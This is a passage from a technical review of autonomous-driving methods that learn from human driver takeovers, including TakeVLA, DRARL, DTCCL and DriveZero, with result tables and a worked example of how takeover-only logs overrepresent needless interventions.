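In the second before a takeover, the car should have acted differently, but the log contains no human action to copy. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language to make up for the missing action. Its method, TakeVLA, trains a *vision-language-action model*, which first writes a short statement of what the car should do and why, then produces a path that depends on that statement.

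The supervisor is the same CARLA program as in TakeAD, with different triggers. It takes over if the car goes half a second without slowing behind another vehicle when it should, if a collision is less than a second away, or if the car is stuck in traffic because it keeps missing chances to change lanes. Since the trigger identifies the reason for the takeover, the program can label the preceding second with a suitable warning. Before a collision, for example, the model learns to write that it must stop now, whereas the original label would have mentioned only slowing to stay behind a vehicle.

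The model then goes through a round of reinforcement learning. The software rebuilds each takeover as a two-second scene seen from above, in which the other traffic follows its recorded paths. The model produces eight different outputs for the scene, and each loses reward for distance from the expert's path and 30 points for every time step in which the car overlaps another vehicle. The learner subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven outputs score −5 and the eighth scores −35, the seven get about +0.4 each and the eighth about −2.6, so training mostly discourages the crash. The model can now discover paths that nobody drove, though it still loses points for departing from the expert's.

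Over one round of training, the effects were:

| Training | Driving score | Success | Average time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With more urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings before the takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With reinforcement learning | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

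Nearly all the improvement in the success rate came from the takeovers themselves. The three additions together raised the success rate by 0.3 points, less than one route in 220. They mainly made the car keep its distance, which may matter more to passengers than the success rate does, since late braking frightens them. After three rounds, the success rate was 73.73%.

On a real road, this method would require knowing why each driver took over. A wrong guess would train the car to announce a danger that wasn't there and then brake for it.

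### Inferring the reason first

In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to work out the reason for a takeover from the log itself, by looking for a road user who did something the car had not encountered in training. Some of the same researchers had worked on *Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to let a car learn from a single takeover because rules that engineers add by hand can conflict with the car's other functions.

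A prediction network learns from the car's past experience how vehicles and pedestrians tend to move. For each object in the log, the network generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the object's real position has a probability below 0.01% under these predictions, its behaviour counts as unfamiliar. The method treats the period from the first unfamiliar moment to the driver's intervention as the reason for the takeover. If no object did anything unfamiliar, the method classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

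For the remaining cases, the software builds a simulated scene around the object responsible. In some training runs, a pedestrian repeats the recorded dash across the road. In others, a behaviour model controls the pedestrian from that moment on, so the car doesn't learn to expect every pedestrian to dash.

The researchers sorted 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou into four classes and rebuilt examples in CARLA. They trained on fewer than 5% of the 100 cases of each kind:

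| Method | Person rushes across: collided | Person rushes across: passed | Vehicle cuts in: collided | Vehicle cuts in: passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the replayed log | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Starting point chosen at random | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

The cars that neither collided nor passed got stuck. With a random starting point, this happened to 39% of cars in the first situation, so a car trained from the wrong starting point can become safer mainly by not moving. Starting the simulated scene at the takeover brought almost no improvement, because the mistake had already happened, and starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

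The test of casual takeovers is less convincing. The researchers used 2,400 single frames of normal driving in place of real takeovers, and the method correctly found no reason to intervene in 92.5% of them. If errors at that rate were independent, a five-second takeover record with two frames a second would produce a false reason more than half the time. Ignoring objects more than 20 metres away raised per-frame accuracy to 99.7%, which would reduce false alarms to about 3% of such records. But in real driving, people are more likely to take over needlessly when someone steps toward the road, which is also when the method is more likely to find something unfamiliar.

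DRARL also discards the kind of override that this report began with. If the car brakes harshly behind a van that is slowing to turn and the driver presses the accelerator, the method finds no reason for the takeover, because the van did nothing unusual, and discards the case as casual. It would probably treat most of the Porsche commuters' preference overrides the same way. This is sensible for a method that aims to prevent collisions and whose reward covers only speed, progress and collisions, but filtering out needless takeovers can also remove the evidence about comfort.

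Carmakers or fleet operators took part in all four of these studies. *Improving While Deployed* and *TakeAD* have authors at the carmaker Changan or its technology company, *Learning from Mistakes* at Xiaomi's electric-car business, and *DRARL* at the ride-hailing company Didi. Their papers describe the tests and the methods they compared, whereas Tesla's demand that customers give a reason for each takeover shows only that the company collects the answers, not that training on them improves its cars.

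### What the logs overrepresent

A fleet that saves data only around takeovers gets a distorted sample of its driving. Suppose cars pass parked vehicles a million times, and drivers take over in half of the dangerous passes and, needlessly, in one of every thousand safe ones.

| | One pass in 1,000 is dangerous | One pass in 10,000 is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous passes | 1,000 | 100 |
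| Needed takeovers | 500 | 50 |
| Needless takeovers | 999 | 1,000 |
| Needless share of the log | 67% | 95% |

The drivers in this invented example are quite restrained, but most of their takeovers are still unnecessary because safe passes are much more common than unsafe ones. The share of unnecessary takeovers also grows as the car improves, so the data of a company that keeps training on its takeovers will get worse unless it finds a way to filter them.

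The log also doesn't show what share of each maneuver drivers object to. Say a fleet changes lanes 10,000 times and brakes harshly 200 times, and drivers override 100 of the lane changes and 50 of the harsh stops. Lane changes then look like twice as big a problem, although drivers objected to 1% of them and to 25% of the harsh stops. Similarly, the 33.5% of takeovers that Ren and colleagues attribute to lane changes depends on how often the cars change lanes as well as on how badly they do it. The quiet half-minutes in their segments don't solve this, because they all come from just before or after a takeover.

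Training on too many takeovers can worsen the car's driving in other situations. Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover-related samples in the imitation stage from 10% to 100%, and the car drove best at 20% and worst at 100%. TakeAD likewise mixes its takeovers with the original demonstrations, and Ren and colleagues leave most of their training targets unchanged. To check whether their robotaxi policy had become overcautious, Zhou and colleagues included tests with pedestrians who sped up only slightly and vehicles that drifted within their lane.

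Generating variations of each takeover is another way to get more training data from a small log. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for automated buses, rearranges the surrounding traffic after each takeover to create safe and unsafe examples on the same route. Its overall planning performance was 48.6% better than with direct retraining. The variations help with a difficult junction that the bus has met once, but they don't provide examples of junctions where its driver never intervened.

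*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trains a camera-based planner without using any human trajectory as a target. It turns driving logs into interactive simulations, trains a policy there by reinforcement learning, and has the planner learn from that policy. The planner led three benchmarks. This approach removes the late corrections from the training targets, but the reinforcement learner again needs a designed reward.

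A cheaper improvement would be to save random stretches of driving in which nobody took over, and to record whether the driver was watching the road. Engineers could then calculate how often drivers take over during each manoeuvre, and give less weight to the lack of a takeover when the driver wasn't watching.
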